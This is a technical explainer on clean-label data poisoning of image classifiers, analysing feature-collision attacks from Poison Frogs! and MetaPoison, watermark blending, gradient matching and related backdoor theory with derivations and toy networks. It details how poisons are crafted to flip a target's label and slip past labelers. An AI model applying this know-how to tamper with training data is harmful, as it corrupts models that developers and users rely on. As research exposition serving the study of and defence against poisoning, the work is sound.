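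When *m* = 0.8, a fairly confident correct answer, and *h* = 4, one poison changes the score to (0.8 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.64, so one is enough. With the same *m* and *h* = 0.05, one poison lowers the score only to about 0.71. Sixteen poisons bring it to exactly zero, and the seventeenth makes it negative. Both targets have the same clean score, but the first has little clean evidence near it in feature space and the second has a lot. Leverage is usually lower in larger training sets.

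The formula also helps explain why the dog-and-fish head was so vulnerable. Its 1,800 clean feature vectors can span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions, which leaves at least 248 in which the clean vectors have no component. Let *u* be the part of the target's feature vector that lies in those unused dimensions. Only the penalty limits the weights there, so *u* contributes ‖*u*‖²/λ to the leverage. If the penalty is weak and *u* is not zero, this contribution is very large, and a single exact collision flips the label whatever the clean score was.

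The effect of *m* is harder to check. Xu and colleagues found some evidence for it. Targets that clean heads had classified confidently throughout training were much harder to flip than those on which the heads had been unsure. They compared only targets that the clean heads still classified correctly at the end of training, so existing misclassifications do not explain the difference. But confidence during training probably also depends on how many similar images the training set contains, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a high *m* from that of a low *h*.

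### Why other images keep their labels

In the same model, the poisons change the score of any other image *x* by

−*k*(1 + *m*) · *f*(*x*)<sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>*f*(*t*) / (1 + *kh*)

The change is small if *x* has little in common with the target, as measured by *f*(*x*)<sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>*f*(*t*). When the leverage comes mostly from the unused dimensions, the denominator is large, but the numerator is not correspondingly large for an ordinary image with almost nothing in the direction of *u*. The head can then fit the poison while hardly changing its other outputs.

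*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this for a related attack. If the poison lies entirely in a direction that clean data do not use, the best linear model trained with the poison gives the same outputs on all clean data as the best one trained without it. This is because the weights split into two perpendicular parts, one that fits the clean data and one that fits the poison. Clean inputs have no component in the poison's direction, so the second part does not affect their outputs.

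Their result covers both squared error and the hinge loss, which many linear classifiers use. The hinge loss stops penalizing an example once the head classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin. With this loss, a poison of length *r* is certain to implant the backdoor if *r* exceeds 1/√*C*, where *C* sets the weight of the training errors relative to the penalty.

Unlike feature collision, this attack changes the test input. The attacker adds a multiple of the poison, which gives the input a component in a direction that clean inputs don't use. Feature collision leaves the target unaltered, so the target must already have such a component. A target exactly like the clean data would have none, and a poison that lay only in that direction could not affect it.

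### When the collision is inexact

In practice, the poison only approximates the target's feature vector. Let *m*<sub>p</sub> be the clean head's score for the poison and *h*<sub>p</sub> = *f*(*p*)<sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>*f*(*p*) its leverage. The product *g* = *f*(*t*)<sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>*f*(*p*) measures how strongly a change in the poison's score affects the target's. The same steps as before show that *k* copies of the poison give the target a score of

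*s* = *m* − *kg*(1 + *m*<sub>p</sub>) / (1 + *kh*<sub>p</sub>)

The factor 1 + *m*<sub>p</sub> is the clean head's error on the poison. An unaltered base image, such as an ordinary photograph of a dog, has no effect if the clean head already scores it at −1, because the factor is then zero. The attacker therefore needs an image that the clean head gets wrong.

As *k* increases, the score approaches *m* − (*g*/*h*<sub>p</sub>)(1 + *m*<sub>p</sub>). The ratio *g*/*h*<sub>p</sub>, the overlap, equals 1 for an exact collision. No number of copies can flip the label unless

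*g*/*h*<sub>p</sub> > *m* / (1 + *m*<sub>p</sub>)

With *m* = *m*<sub>p</sub> = 0.8, the overlap has to exceed about 0.44. The following table uses the same two scores, with *h*<sub>p</sub> = 4.

| Overlap | Target's score after one poison | Limit with unlimited copies | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.64 | −1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.08 | No number is enough |

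Adding copies of the poison eventually stops helping because each copy makes the head fit the poison's label more closely. Once the poison's score is close to −1, there is almost no error left to correct, so further copies hardly change the weights. If the target has not crossed the boundary by then, the attacker needs a closer collision or a different poison. Bullseye Polytope takes the second approach and, as Han and colleagues describe it, surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, so no single one has to match the target exactly.

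A poison's feature vector can be close to the target's in ordinary distance and still have low overlap with it, because the matrix *A*<sup>−1</sup> gives the most weight to directions that clean images use least. This would happen if the poison matched the target well in the heavily used directions but missed it in the others. The attacker needs only the feature extractor to calculate the distance, but also needs the clean training images to calculate the overlap. The stopping distance of 3 in *Poison Frogs!* was evidently small enough for the dog-and-fish task, but the same distance could give a weaker overlap with other training data.

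Cross-entropy would change these thresholds. Under squared error, an example's pull on the weights grows in proportion to its error, without limit. Under cross-entropy with two classes, the pull depends on the probability that the head gives to the wrong label, so a single poison's pull is bounded. But clean images that the head classifies with near certainty exert almost no pull, so they do less to counteract the poison. The formulas alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger in a real head. Under either loss, an exact collision gives the poison and the target identical scores.

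### Comparison with two analyses of backdoors

Two theoretical studies of backdoors reach formulas of the same form. In Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, the clean inputs are random vectors with labels of +1 and −1. The attacker takes a fraction θ of the training inputs, all from those labeled −1, adds a common signal of strength α to each, and changes their labels to +1. When the penalty is negligible, the average score of a new input carrying the signal is, by their formula,

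2α²θ / (1 + α²θ)

There are *k* = θ*n* poisons among *n* training inputs, and with random clean data the signal has a leverage *h* of about α²/*n*, so the product α²θ corresponds to *kh*. As in the collision formula, the effect is proportional to the number of poisons at first and then levels off.

The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake. When there are far more training inputs than features, solving Granziol and Flynn's regression directly gives α²θ/(1 + α²θ), which levels off at 1, the poisons' label. A limit of 2 would mean that the head overshoots that label. The factor does not affect the shape of the curve. Granziol and Flynn acknowledge that their theory does not extend to deep networks, although their experiments on such networks show a similar steep rise and plateau.

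Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, replaces the linear head with kernel ridge regression, which predicts an input's score from its similarity to each training example. He uses it as a model of very wide neural networks. For *k* poisons clustered tightly around one point, he finds that the score of a test input carrying the trigger shifts toward the poisons' label by

*K*<sub>0</sub>*k* / (*c* + *K*<sub>1</sub>*k*)

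where *K*<sub>0</sub> is the similarity between the test input and the poisons, *K*<sub>1</sub> is the similarity of a poison to itself, and *c* is the penalty strength times the number of training examples. The shift levels off at *K*<sub>0</sub>/*K*<sub>1</sub>, which plays the same role as the overlap *g*/*h*<sub>p</sub>. A poor match therefore limits the attack here too, however many copies the attacker adds.

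The two models differ mainly in how they treat clean data. Granziol assumes that interactions between the poisons and the clean examples are negligible at the test input. His formula therefore has no counterpart to *m*<sub>p</sub>, so nearby clean images do not reduce the poisons' leverage in it. This assumption is doubtful for a collision attack, because clean images of the target's own class may lie close to the poison and counteract its effect.

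He pays particular attention to near-clones, which are poisons with very high kernel similarity to the test input. With an exponential kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, near-clones shift the score by almost the full amount but leave hardly any curvature in the loss around the test input. A defense that looks for unusual curvature could therefore miss them. This part of the theory requires a nonlinear kernel.

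Granziol's experiments with deep networks test mislabeled backdoor images, not clean-label collisions. In one experiment, he added an L-shaped mark to some CIFAR-10 images, relabeled them as a single class, and trained a 110-layer network from scratch at a poison fraction of 1%. In the trained network, adding the mark to images of the other nine classes reduced the distance between their average feature vectors and that class's average to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its original value. The network learned during training to place marked images closer to that class. A frozen extractor can't learn to do this, so a collision attacker has to make the poison's features match the target's before the classifier is trained.

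## What end-to-end retraining does to a collision

Fine-tuning every layer changes the feature extractor that the attacker used to compute the collision. Shafahi and colleagues examined this case with a single poison and found that retraining separated the poison from its target, and the target kept its correct label.

### One poison on a small network

*Poison Frogs!* used a scaled-down AlexNet for CIFAR-10, with two convolutional layers of 64 filters each, followed by fully connected layers with 384, 192 and 10 outputs. The feature vector therefore has 192 entries, though the paper gives 193, perhaps because it counts a constant term. The network was small because measuring success rates meant retraining all of it hundreds of times. After 200 epochs on clean data, it classified every training image correctly but only 74.5% of the test images.

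Shafahi and colleagues picked two classes at random, airplane for the target and frog for the base image. They computed the poison on the pretrained network, added it to the clean data and retrained every layer for 10 epochs, with minibatches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.0000185. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, an epoch has 391 minibatches, one of which contains the poison. The poison therefore contributed directly to only 10 of about 3,900 updates, which was enough for the network to learn the poison's label.

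Shafahi and colleagues plotted the feature vectors before and after retraining. In the pretrained network, the poison lay on top of the target, among the airplanes. In the retrained network, the poison lay among the frogs and the target was still among the airplanes.

To draw 192-dimensional vectors on a flat page, they projected them onto two axes. The first axis runs along the line between the average feature vectors of the two classes:

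*u* = μ<sub>frog</sub> − μ<sub>airplane</sub>

The second axis comes from *w*, the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary between frogs and airplanes. Subtracting the part of *w* that points along *u* leaves a vector perpendicular to *u*:

*w*<sub>⊥</sub> = *w* − (*w* · *u* / ‖*u*‖²) *u*

Since *w* is a combination of these two axes, an image's position in the plot determines *w* · *f*(*x*), so the plot correctly shows which side of the boundary each image is on. It is less reliable for distances, because two images that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the other 190 dimensions. The overlap between poison and target is therefore consistent with a collision but does not prove one. Better evidence for the collision is that the attacker's search minimized the distance in all 192 dimensions.

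Shafahi and colleagues report that the decision boundary turned by only fractions of a degree under end-to-end fine-tuning. They found this odd, since it had turned by 23 degrees on average when the extractor was frozen. They measured the smaller angle in trials with 50 poisons each, so applying it to a single poison is an inference. The frozen-extractor trials also used a randomly initialized head and a learning rate about 540 times higher, so the poison may not account for the whole difference between the two angles.

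The plot is better evidence of what happened. If the boundary stays almost still and the poison changes sides, the poison's feature vector must have moved, so the layers below the head must have changed. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the move to the shallow layers, where they say retraining corrects imperfections in the early filters that the poison exploits. But the plot shows only the last hidden layer, and a change in any of the four layers of weights below the head could have moved the poison.

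Shafahi et al. conclude that the attacker's optimization and the victim's training work against each other, so a single poison image may fail even when the target is an extreme outlier. In effect, the retraining acted as adversarial training, teaching the network to classify the altered frog as a frog without causing it to mislabel the airplane.

### How a training step on the poison affects the target

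Let *s*(*x*) be the airplane score minus the frog score, and let θ stand for all the weights in the network. The poison has the label "frog" but a positive *s*, so training lowers *s*(*p*). One small gradient step changes the weights by −η∇<sub>θ</sub>*s*(*p*), where η combines the learning rate with the size of the error. For a small enough step, the two scores change by

Δ*s*(*p*) = −η‖∇<sub>θ</sub>*s*(*p*)‖²

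Δ*s*(*t*) = −η ∇<sub>θ</sub>*s*(*p*) · ∇<sub>θ</sub>*s*(*t*)

The target's score thus changes in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, derive this relation for neural networks in general. They measure how similar two inputs are to a network by dividing the change in the target's score by the change in the poison's. If the ratio is 1, both scores change by the same amount, and if it is 0, the target's score doesn't change. They reject simply comparing outputs, since a network can produce the same output for different reasons. In a feature collision, for example, the pretrained network gives the poison and the target the same score, but it computes that score from a picture of a frog in one case and a picture of an airplane in the other.

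The inner product is a sum over all the weights, so each layer contributes a share. A weight that carries an activation *a*<sub>i</sub> into a neuron has a gradient equal to *a*<sub>i</sub> times that neuron's effect on the score. Charpiat and colleagues therefore rewrite the inner product as

∇<sub>θ</sub>*s*(*p*) · ∇<sub>θ</sub>*s*(*t*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) *a*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)

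The sum runs over the activations in all layers, starting with the pixel values. λ<sub>i</sub> is the total, over all neurons that receive activation *i*, of each neuron's effect on the poison's score times its effect on the target's score.

For the head, the activations are the features, so its share is *f*(*p*) · *f*(*t*), ignoring constants. In a collision this is nearly ‖*f*(*p*)‖², the head's share when the poison is compared with itself. If the extractor is frozen, no other layer contributes, so the ratio is close to 1 and the target crosses the boundary with the poison.

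End-to-end fine-tuning adds the shares of the other layers. In the small AlexNet, the layer below the head turns 384 activations, *h*, into the 192 features. In an exact collision, the same features are active for both images, and this layer's share is

(*h*(*p*) · *h*(*t*)) × Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>²

where the sum covers the active features. The collision fixes the second factor but not the first, because many different sets of 384 activations produce the same 192 features. Closer to the input the match generally gets worse, and the poison's pixels are almost exactly those of the frog. The poison's own gradient can be large in these layers while having little in common with the target's. Training can then correct the poison mainly through weights that have little effect on the target's score.

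The earlier layers' shares can be positive, negative or zero. Convolutional layers complicate the comparison because they apply the same filter at every position in the image. Charpiat and colleagues show that the two images then need to agree only in a sum over positions, weighted by each position's effect on the score. A frog and an airplane could therefore share some gradient in an early layer even if they do not match at any position.

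For networks without such weight sharing, Charpiat and colleagues prove that two inputs with identical gradients also have identical activations in every layer, apart from activations that do not affect the output. Matching only the last hidden layer is therefore not enough to make a poison's gradient identical to the target's.

Charpiat and colleagues were studying how to align satellite images with maps. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) applies similar reasoning to a poisoning attack. A clean-label attacker cannot insert the target with the wrong label, but can try to imitate the gradient that the mislabeled target would produce. With a frozen extractor, a collision does this automatically, because the head's gradient for an image depends only on the image's label and feature vector. When every layer is trainable, the attacker has to imitate the gradient in every layer,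 so the paper's objective includes all of the network's weights.

### A toy network

In this invented example, the input is three numbers: the amount of airplane content, the amount of frog content and the strength of a faint pattern that a person would overlook. The network computes one feature, the weighted sum of these numbers with weights 1, −1 and 10, and classifies the input as "airplane" if the sum is positive.

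The target is (1, 0, 0), so its feature is 1. An ordinary frog, (0, 1, 0), has a feature of −1. The attacker adds a little of the pattern to the frog to make the poison, (0, 1, 0.2). Its feature is −1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1, so it collides exactly with the target. If the three weights are frozen, no head can separate the two.

Suppose instead that the victim can train the three weights. The gradient of the feature with respect to the weights is just the input, so a step of size η on the poison subtracts η × (0, 1, 0.2) from them. The new weights are 1, −1 − η and 10 − 0.2η, and the poison's feature becomes

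−(1 + η) + 0.2 × (10 − 0.2η) = 1 − 1.04η

The target's feature is still 1 because the target contains only the kind of content whose weight did not change. In terms of gradients, the inner product of (0, 1, 0.2) and (1, 0, 0) is zero.

Moving the poison to −1, where the ordinary frog started, requires a total η of about 1.92. The weights are then about 1, −2.92 and 9.62. Most of the correction comes from a stronger response to frog content, while the weight on the attacker's pattern falls by only 4%. Retraining can therefore neutralize a poison while leaving most of the sensitivity that the attacker exploited, so "correcting imperfections" is only one possible description of retraining.

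This version leaves out the head, which is the part whose update moves the target along with the poison. To include it, let the score be *v* times the feature, where *v* is trainable and starts at 1. The gradients for the poison and the target are now (0, 1, 0.2, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and the ratio is 1/2.04, so the first step moves the target about half as far as the poison. The table shows what happens if the victim keeps training on the poison alone, in very small steps, until the poison's score reaches −1.

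| Stage | Head weight *v* | Poison's feature | Poison's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison's feature reaches zero | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Poison's score reaches −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

At first, lowering the head weight *v* helps lower the poison's score, and the target's score falls too. Once the poison's feature is negative, raising *v* lowers the poison's score further, so *v* rises again and the target's score recovers. At the end, *v* is back at exactly its starting value, the poison is on the frog side, and the target is still classified as an airplane, as in the plots from the 2018 experiment.

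The outcome depends on the starting weights. If the head weight *v* started at 0.9, it would pass through zero before the poison's feature did, and the target would end with a score of about −0.95. But a negative head weight would also misclassify ordinary frogs and airplanes. In real training, the errors on those images would push the weight back, because they far outnumber a single poison.

### Evidence from poisons matched at one or several layers

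*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* tests the layer-by-layer explanation more directly. Its attack uses five altered images of ships, whose feature vectors surround that of a target image of a frog instead of each colliding with it. The attacker computes the altered images on substitute networks. In the end-to-end test, the victim fine-tuned every layer on 500 images.

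Poisons built only from last-layer features almost never worked when the victim retrained the whole network. They failed against every target on a ResNet50 victim, even though the attacker's substitute networks included that architecture. The same kind of poison succeeded about half the time or more against most networks when the victim froze the feature extractor. According to the paper, this is because a whole network can learn to distinguish the altered ships from the target, while a linear head on fixed features cannot. Consistent with this, poisons succeeded more often against smaller networks such as ResNet18 than against larger ones.

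Surrounding the target at several depths at once raised the success rate above 60% on every victim whose design was among the substitutes. The gradient explanation predicts this improvement, because surrounding the target at several depths increases the overlap in the earlier layers. The result is not conclusive, because the paper notes that the improvement could also come from cutting networks off at different depths, which gives the attacker a more varied set of substitutes. The poisons also had to transfer to weights the attacker did not know, so retraining alone may not explain the near-total failure of the last-layer version.

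### MetaPoison's criticism

According to *MetaPoison*, a collision attack requires the attacker to know the victim's feature extractor, and the extractor "cannot substantially change after the poison is introduced". In the toy network, the weights on airplane content and on the pattern barely changed, but the collision still disappeared. Training to reduce the error on the poison pushes the extractor toward the change that separates the poison from the target, so an extractor can undo the attack while staying almost the same for ordinary images.

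*MetaPoison* also compares its attack experimentally with the 2018 method of Shafahi and colleagues, using their fine-tuning set-up. The MetaPoison attack simulates two training steps and adjusts the poison's pixels according to how those steps change the loss on the target, so it accounts for changes in every layer. The tests used frogs as poisons against airplanes and dogs against birds, with 30 randomly chosen targets per pair and up to 70 poisons among the 50,000 training images. Without a watermark of the target in the poisons, the 2018 method failed, while MetaPoison succeeded. With a watermark of 30% opacity, the 2018 method worked against some targets, but MetaPoison needed far fewer poisons and reached a 100% success rate with about 25.

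This result is in tension with the paper's introduction, which lists fine-tuning among the settings where collision attacks work. In the paper's own comparison, the attacks work under fine-tuning only with the watermark, which does more than create a collision in the last hidden layer.

Plots of the last hidden layer, made with the same kind of projection, show five successful MetaPoison images before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the poisons did not collide with the target or even lie among the images of its class. After fine-tuning, the target had crossed the boundary into the poisons' class. An attack on a trainable network can therefore succeed without a last-layer collision, and the failure of the single altered frog shows that a collision does not guarantee success.

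### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

A victim who fine-tunes every layer starts from the extractor that the attacker used, so the collision exists at the first update. The attack then depends on whether the target crosses the decision boundary before training separates the features of the poison and target images.

Training from scratch has no such starting point. *MetaPoison* shows that the last hidden layer of a randomly initialized network does not yet separate even the two classes well, and the network may never develop features in which the poison and the target coincide. The poison is also in the training data from the beginning, labeled "frog", so the victim network learns its features while being trained to classify the poison as a frog. *MetaPoison* tested collision poisons made from dogs against target birds in this setting, and none of the attacks succeeded, whatever the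 number of poisons.

As recently as 2026, Han and colleagues tested the two regimes with different attacks. They used feature collision only where the attacker knows the victim's pretrained extractor, and the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch.

This limits the attack's practical use. Collisions work best on fine-tuning datasets, but *MetaPoison* points out that poisons may be harder to insert into these datasets, which tend to be small and well curated.

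## Watermark blending and varied base images

Retraining separated the single altered frog from its target because the two pictures had almost nothing in common except their last-layer features. Shafahi and colleagues therefore put some of the target's own pixels into the poison. Before the search for a collision begins, the attacker replaces the base image with a blend:

*b* ← γ*t* + (1 − γ)*b*

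The opacity, γ, is the target's share of the blend. With γ = 0.3, the result looks like a photograph of a frog with a faint airplane over it. The attacker also makes many poisons instead of one, each from a different frog photograph but with the same airplane watermark.

The search for a collision then works as before, except that *b* is now the blended image, so the pixel penalty does not apply to the watermark itself.

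Blending had already been used before 2018. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) attacked face-recognition systems with poisons that carried a faint pattern. About 50 such poisons among roughly 600,000 training images gave a success rate above 90%, although the attacker knew neither the network nor the training data. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) writes the 2017 blend as *x*′ = λ*k* + (1 − λ)*x*, where *k* is the pattern and λ its opacity, which is the same weighted sum as the 2018 blend.

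However, that attacker supplies the labels along with the images and, as in other backdoor attacks, has to show the pattern again at test time. Shafahi and colleagues' attack doesn't need an added pattern at test time because the watermark is the target image itself. The airplane appears at 30% opacity during training and at full opacity at test time.

### Why retraining cannot easily remove the overlap

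The filters in a network's first layer compute weighted sums of pixel values, so their response to a blend is a blend of their responses. Let *W* stand for the first layer's weights, *b* for the original frog photograph and δ for the changes that the search adds. Ignoring constants, the poison's response is

*Wp* = γ*Wt* + (1 − γ)*Wb* + *W*δ

This equation holds for any weights, including the retrained ones. At γ = 0.3, the poison's first-layer response always contains 30% of the target's response, and retraining cannot remove that part without also removing the filters' response to the target. The collision in the last hidden layer can be lost when the weights change, because the attacker computed δ for one particular set of weights. Shafahi and colleagues describe the purpose of the watermark as "some inseparable feature overlap".

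The overlap is not guaranteed past the first layer. A neuron that outputs zero below some threshold can respond to the full airplane but not to one at 30% strength, so a deep network can still learn to tell the poison from the target. If there is only one watermarked frog, the network can also do this easily by responding more strongly to that particular frog.

The base images need to vary so that the poison images have little in common beyond being frogs and containing traces of the target airplane. With 50 different frogs, learning to recognize one does little to correct the classifier's errors on the other 49, but treating traces of the airplane as evidence for "frog" helps correct all 50 and also moves the target toward the frog class.

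Shafahi and colleagues explain that, to resist the attack, the network must find features that separate every poison from the target while still grouping the target with the airplanes. They argue that a high diversity of base images prevents a "moderately-sized" network from doing this. Their evidence comes from the small AlexNet, and a larger network may be able to learn features that AlexNet could not.

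### The target moves and the boundary stays

Under end-to-end fine-tuning, the decision boundary barely rotates, even when an attack with 50 watermarked poisons succeeds. Feature plots of a successful attack show that the target moves from the airplane cluster to the frog cluster, which also contains the poisons.

Shafahi and colleagues call this a fundamentally different mechanism from the one in frozen-extractor training, where the boundary turns. The attack in *MetaPoison* also moved the target across the boundary, but without a watermark, so the mechanism isn't specific to watermarking. Moving the target may be how an attack succeeds whenever the feature extractor can change.

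### Removing one ingredient at a time

Shafahi and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one part of the attack at a time to test whether every part was necessary. The full attack used 50 poison images made from randomly chosen frog images, a 30% watermark and the collision search. The target was a single airplane image, which the network classified as an airplane with about 70% probability before the attack.

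The full version succeeded, and most of the target's movement took place in the first epoch of retraining. The attack failed in each of the other three versions:

- All 50 poisons came from a single frog. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this failure to the effect of adversarial training.
- The poisons had different base images and the watermark, but the attacker skipped the collision search.
- The poisons had different base images and the collision search, but no watermark.

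"Poison Frogs!" concludes that the attack requires all three techniques. The evidence is thin because the ablation covers a single target and reports feature plots but no success rates. The plots show which side of the boundary the target airplane ended up on, but not how often the attack would work against other targets with one technique removed. An airplane that the clean network classified with less confidence might have crossed the boundary without the watermark.

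The evidence for the watermark is stronger than for the other two ingredients. *MetaPoison* calls the watermark "critical" to the 2018 results, and in its comparison over many targets, the 2018 method failed without one. That comparison did not test poisons made from a single base image or poisons made without the search.

### The toy network with a watermark

The toy network with weights 1, −1 and 10 gives the same four outcomes as the ablation if the single number for frog content becomes 50 numbers, one for each base image, so that each frog has its own direction. All 50 have a weight of −1. The examples below show only the number for the frog in question. The head stays fixed, which roughly matches the experiments, where the boundary barely moved.

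The target is still (1, 0, 0), with a feature of 1. Blending it with a frog at γ = 0.3 gives (0.3, 0.7, 0), whose feature is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The attacker then adds 0.14 of the faint pattern, which raises the feature by 1.4. The poison is (0.3, 0.7, 0.14), and its feature of 1 collides with the target's.

Suppose that the victim takes one training step of size η on all 50 poisons together. The step subtracts η times the sum of their inputs from the weights. The weight on airplane content falls by 50 × 0.3η = 15η and the weight on the pattern by 50 × 0.14η = 7η. The weight on each frog falls by only 0.7η, because only one poison contains that frog. The target consists entirely of airplane content, so its feature falls by 15η, while each poison's feature falls by

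0.3 × 15η + 0.7 × 0.7η + 0.14 × 7η = 5.97η

The target therefore falls about two and a half times as fast as the poisons and reaches the boundary first. At that moment each poison still has a feature of about 0.6, on the airplane side. Training continues in order to correct the poisons, and this pushes the target further onto the frog side.

If all 50 poisons come from the same frog, the weight on that frog falls by 50 × 0.7η = 35η. The target's feature still falls by 15η, but each poison's now falls by

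0.3 × 15η + 0.7 × 35η + 0.14 × 7η = 29.98η

The poisons cross the boundary when the target is still at 0.5, so the network classifies them correctly before the target changes sides. The failure is narrow, because if training continued until the poisons reached −1, where an ordinary frog starts, the target would end up almost exactly at zero.

The table compares the four versions. It assumes that training ignores any image already on the correct side of the boundary.

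| Version | Poison's feature at the start | Fall of the target per step | Fall of each poison per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 15η | 6η | Target crosses first |
| One base image | 1 | 15η | 30η | Poisons cross first |
| No collision search | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to correct |
| No watermark | 1 | 0 | 3η | Only the poisons move |

Without the search, the network already classifies the blend as a frog, so training on it with that label barely changes the network. The loss pushes the blend, and the target with it, only slightly farther toward the frogs. Chen and colleagues did not need a collision because their attacker chose the labels, and a photograph of one person labeled with another person's name produces a large error by itself. A clean-label attacker has to create the error by altering a picture labeled "frog" so that the network represents it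 as an airplane.

Without the watermark, the poison is (0, 1, 0.2), as in the original example. Adding more such poisons doesn't help because none of them contains airplane content.

In the toy network, three poisons from different frogs would be enough for the target to cross first. Real attacks needed dozens, and their success rate rose with the number of poisons. One likely reason is that the toy network leaves out the clean training data, which counteract the shift. Fifty poisons at 30% opacity move the weight on airplane content as far as 15 copies of the target labeled "frog" would. But as soon as that weight falls, the scores of clean airplanes fall too, and training on those airplanes raises the weight again.

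CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes. If they all had the same content as the target, they would easily outweigh 15 mislabeled copies. The first number in the toy input should therefore stand for content in the target photograph that few clean images share.

Clean data would also help explain why opacity matters. At γ = 0.2, the target in the toy network still crosses before the poisons, but it falls by 10η per step instead of 15η, so clean airplanes are more likely to hold it in place. Shafahi and colleagues did find a lower success rate at 20% opacity than at 30%.

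### Are watermarked poisons still clean-label?

A watermark changes each pixel value by γ(*t* − *b*). Where the target has a value of 200 and the frog has 100, a 30% watermark gives 130, a change of 30. *MetaPoison* calls a perturbation bound of ε = 8 standard, and Schwarzschild and colleagues adopted the same bound for their benchmark. A 30% watermark stays within that bound only where the two pictures differ by 26 or less. Where they differ by 100, the opacity would have to be 8%. In 2026, Han and colleagues added ε = 22 as a stronger setting than the usual 8 and 16, but a change of 30 exceeds that bound too.

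A pixel bound only roughly predicts what people notice. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) states that human experts detect watermarks more easily as the opacity rises, but that choosing a safe opacity seems to require careful manual inspection because simple distance measurements are not enough.

Judging by eye, Shafahi and colleagues found 30% watermarks on CIFAR-10 images often hard to recognize and 50% watermarks noticeable. They thought an unsuspecting labeler would almost certainly still call a picture with a 30% watermark a frog. They acknowledge that the result depends on the classes. Dogs with a bird watermark looked less disturbed than frogs with an airplane watermark, and some of those frogs did not look clean. Shafahi and colleagues add that a labeler doesn't know the target or see all the poisons side by side.

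This defense has some merit. A labeler going through all 5,000 frogs would see a watermarked one about once every hundred pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so the frogs are already blurry, and the same overlay might be more obvious in a large photograph. But Shafahi and colleagues give only their own impression and report no test with independent labelers.

Schwarzschild and colleagues were more critical, under the heading "'Clean' attacks are sometimes dirty". Their example is the cat that the collision attack made unrecognizable. Their version of the attack combined a 30% watermark with a search that had no pixel bound, so the example doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the watermark. They also don't report what share of the poisons looked this bad.

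The search can make the target visible even without a watermark. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* reports obvious patterns of the target in collision poisons. In one example, where pictures of hooks were altered to collide with a picture of a fish, one poison showed a fish's tail and another showed almost a whole fish. According to the paper, matching every entry of the feature vector imposes hundreds to thousands of constraints on each image, and meeting them often adds patterns of the target to the image. The poisons in that example had to collide in several networks at once, which adds constraints, so an attack on a single known network may leave fainter traces.

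Part of the disagreement comes from using "clean" for two requirements. The attack needs the labeler to write "frog", and a frog with a faint airplane over it may well meet that requirement. It is harder to get an image past an inspector who is looking for tampering, so an image can be labeled as intended and still fail inspection, while the unrecognizable cat fails on both counts.

Shafahi and colleagues also suggest adding the target as a visible part of the scene. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label, so an attacker could place the airplane at a higher opacity in the sky behind a frog. To make a face-recognition system mistake Bob for Alice, the attacker could add Bob to group photographs in which Alice appears. Such pictures could look natural and keep their correct labels despite very large pixel changes. The researchers report no experiment on this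 proposal, which would suit large photographs better than the tiny CIFAR-10 images on which they tested the watermark.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how well the attack works when the poisons have to stay close to their base images. They fine-tuned every layer of the small AlexNet and used 50 poisons per attack. With the 30% watermark and no pixel bound, the attack succeeded in 92% of 100 trials. At ε = 8, it succeeded in 7%. The bound restricts the collision search, and if it applies to the original photograph, it also removes most of the watermark, so we can't tell from this test which effect weakened the attack more. But the high success rate in this set-up depended on changes larger than the standard bound permits.

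## How success depends on the victim's training set-up

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the 92% success rate in a close copy of the fine-tuning experiment in *Poison Frogs!*. They changed one condition of this baseline at a time, and most of the changes brought the rate below 20%. They then built a benchmark, a fixed set of conditions for comparing poisoning attacks.

Each trial used one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image, a base class and base images, all chosen at random. Each test had 100 trials. Earlier studies had mostly used fewer trials and a single pair of classes, and the 2018 experiments mostly used frog bases to attack airplane targets. In the reproduced set-up, the attack succeeded less often with that pair (80%) than with random pairs (92%).

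With 100 trials, chance typically shifts a rate near 50% by about 5 percentage points and a rate near 5% by about 2, so small differences between the results below mean little.

### Fine-tuning on the pretraining data

In the baseline, the victim retrains the small AlexNet for 20 epochs on the same CIFAR-10 images it was first trained on, now including the 50 watermarked poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this isn't transfer learning in the usual sense, because there is no new dataset. In effect, the attacker alters the training set only for the last few epochs.

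Fine-tuning a network on images it has already learned probably helps the attacker, although no experiment isolates the effect. The pretrained AlexNet already classified 99.99% of its training images correctly, so most of them have small errors and change the weights little during fine-tuning. The network has not seen the poisons before and misclassifies them, so at first they can account for much of the change. When the classes are new, the linear head starts from random weights, so the clean images have large errors too. Training on clean images from the target's class then moves the target toward its correct label, which counteracts the poisons.

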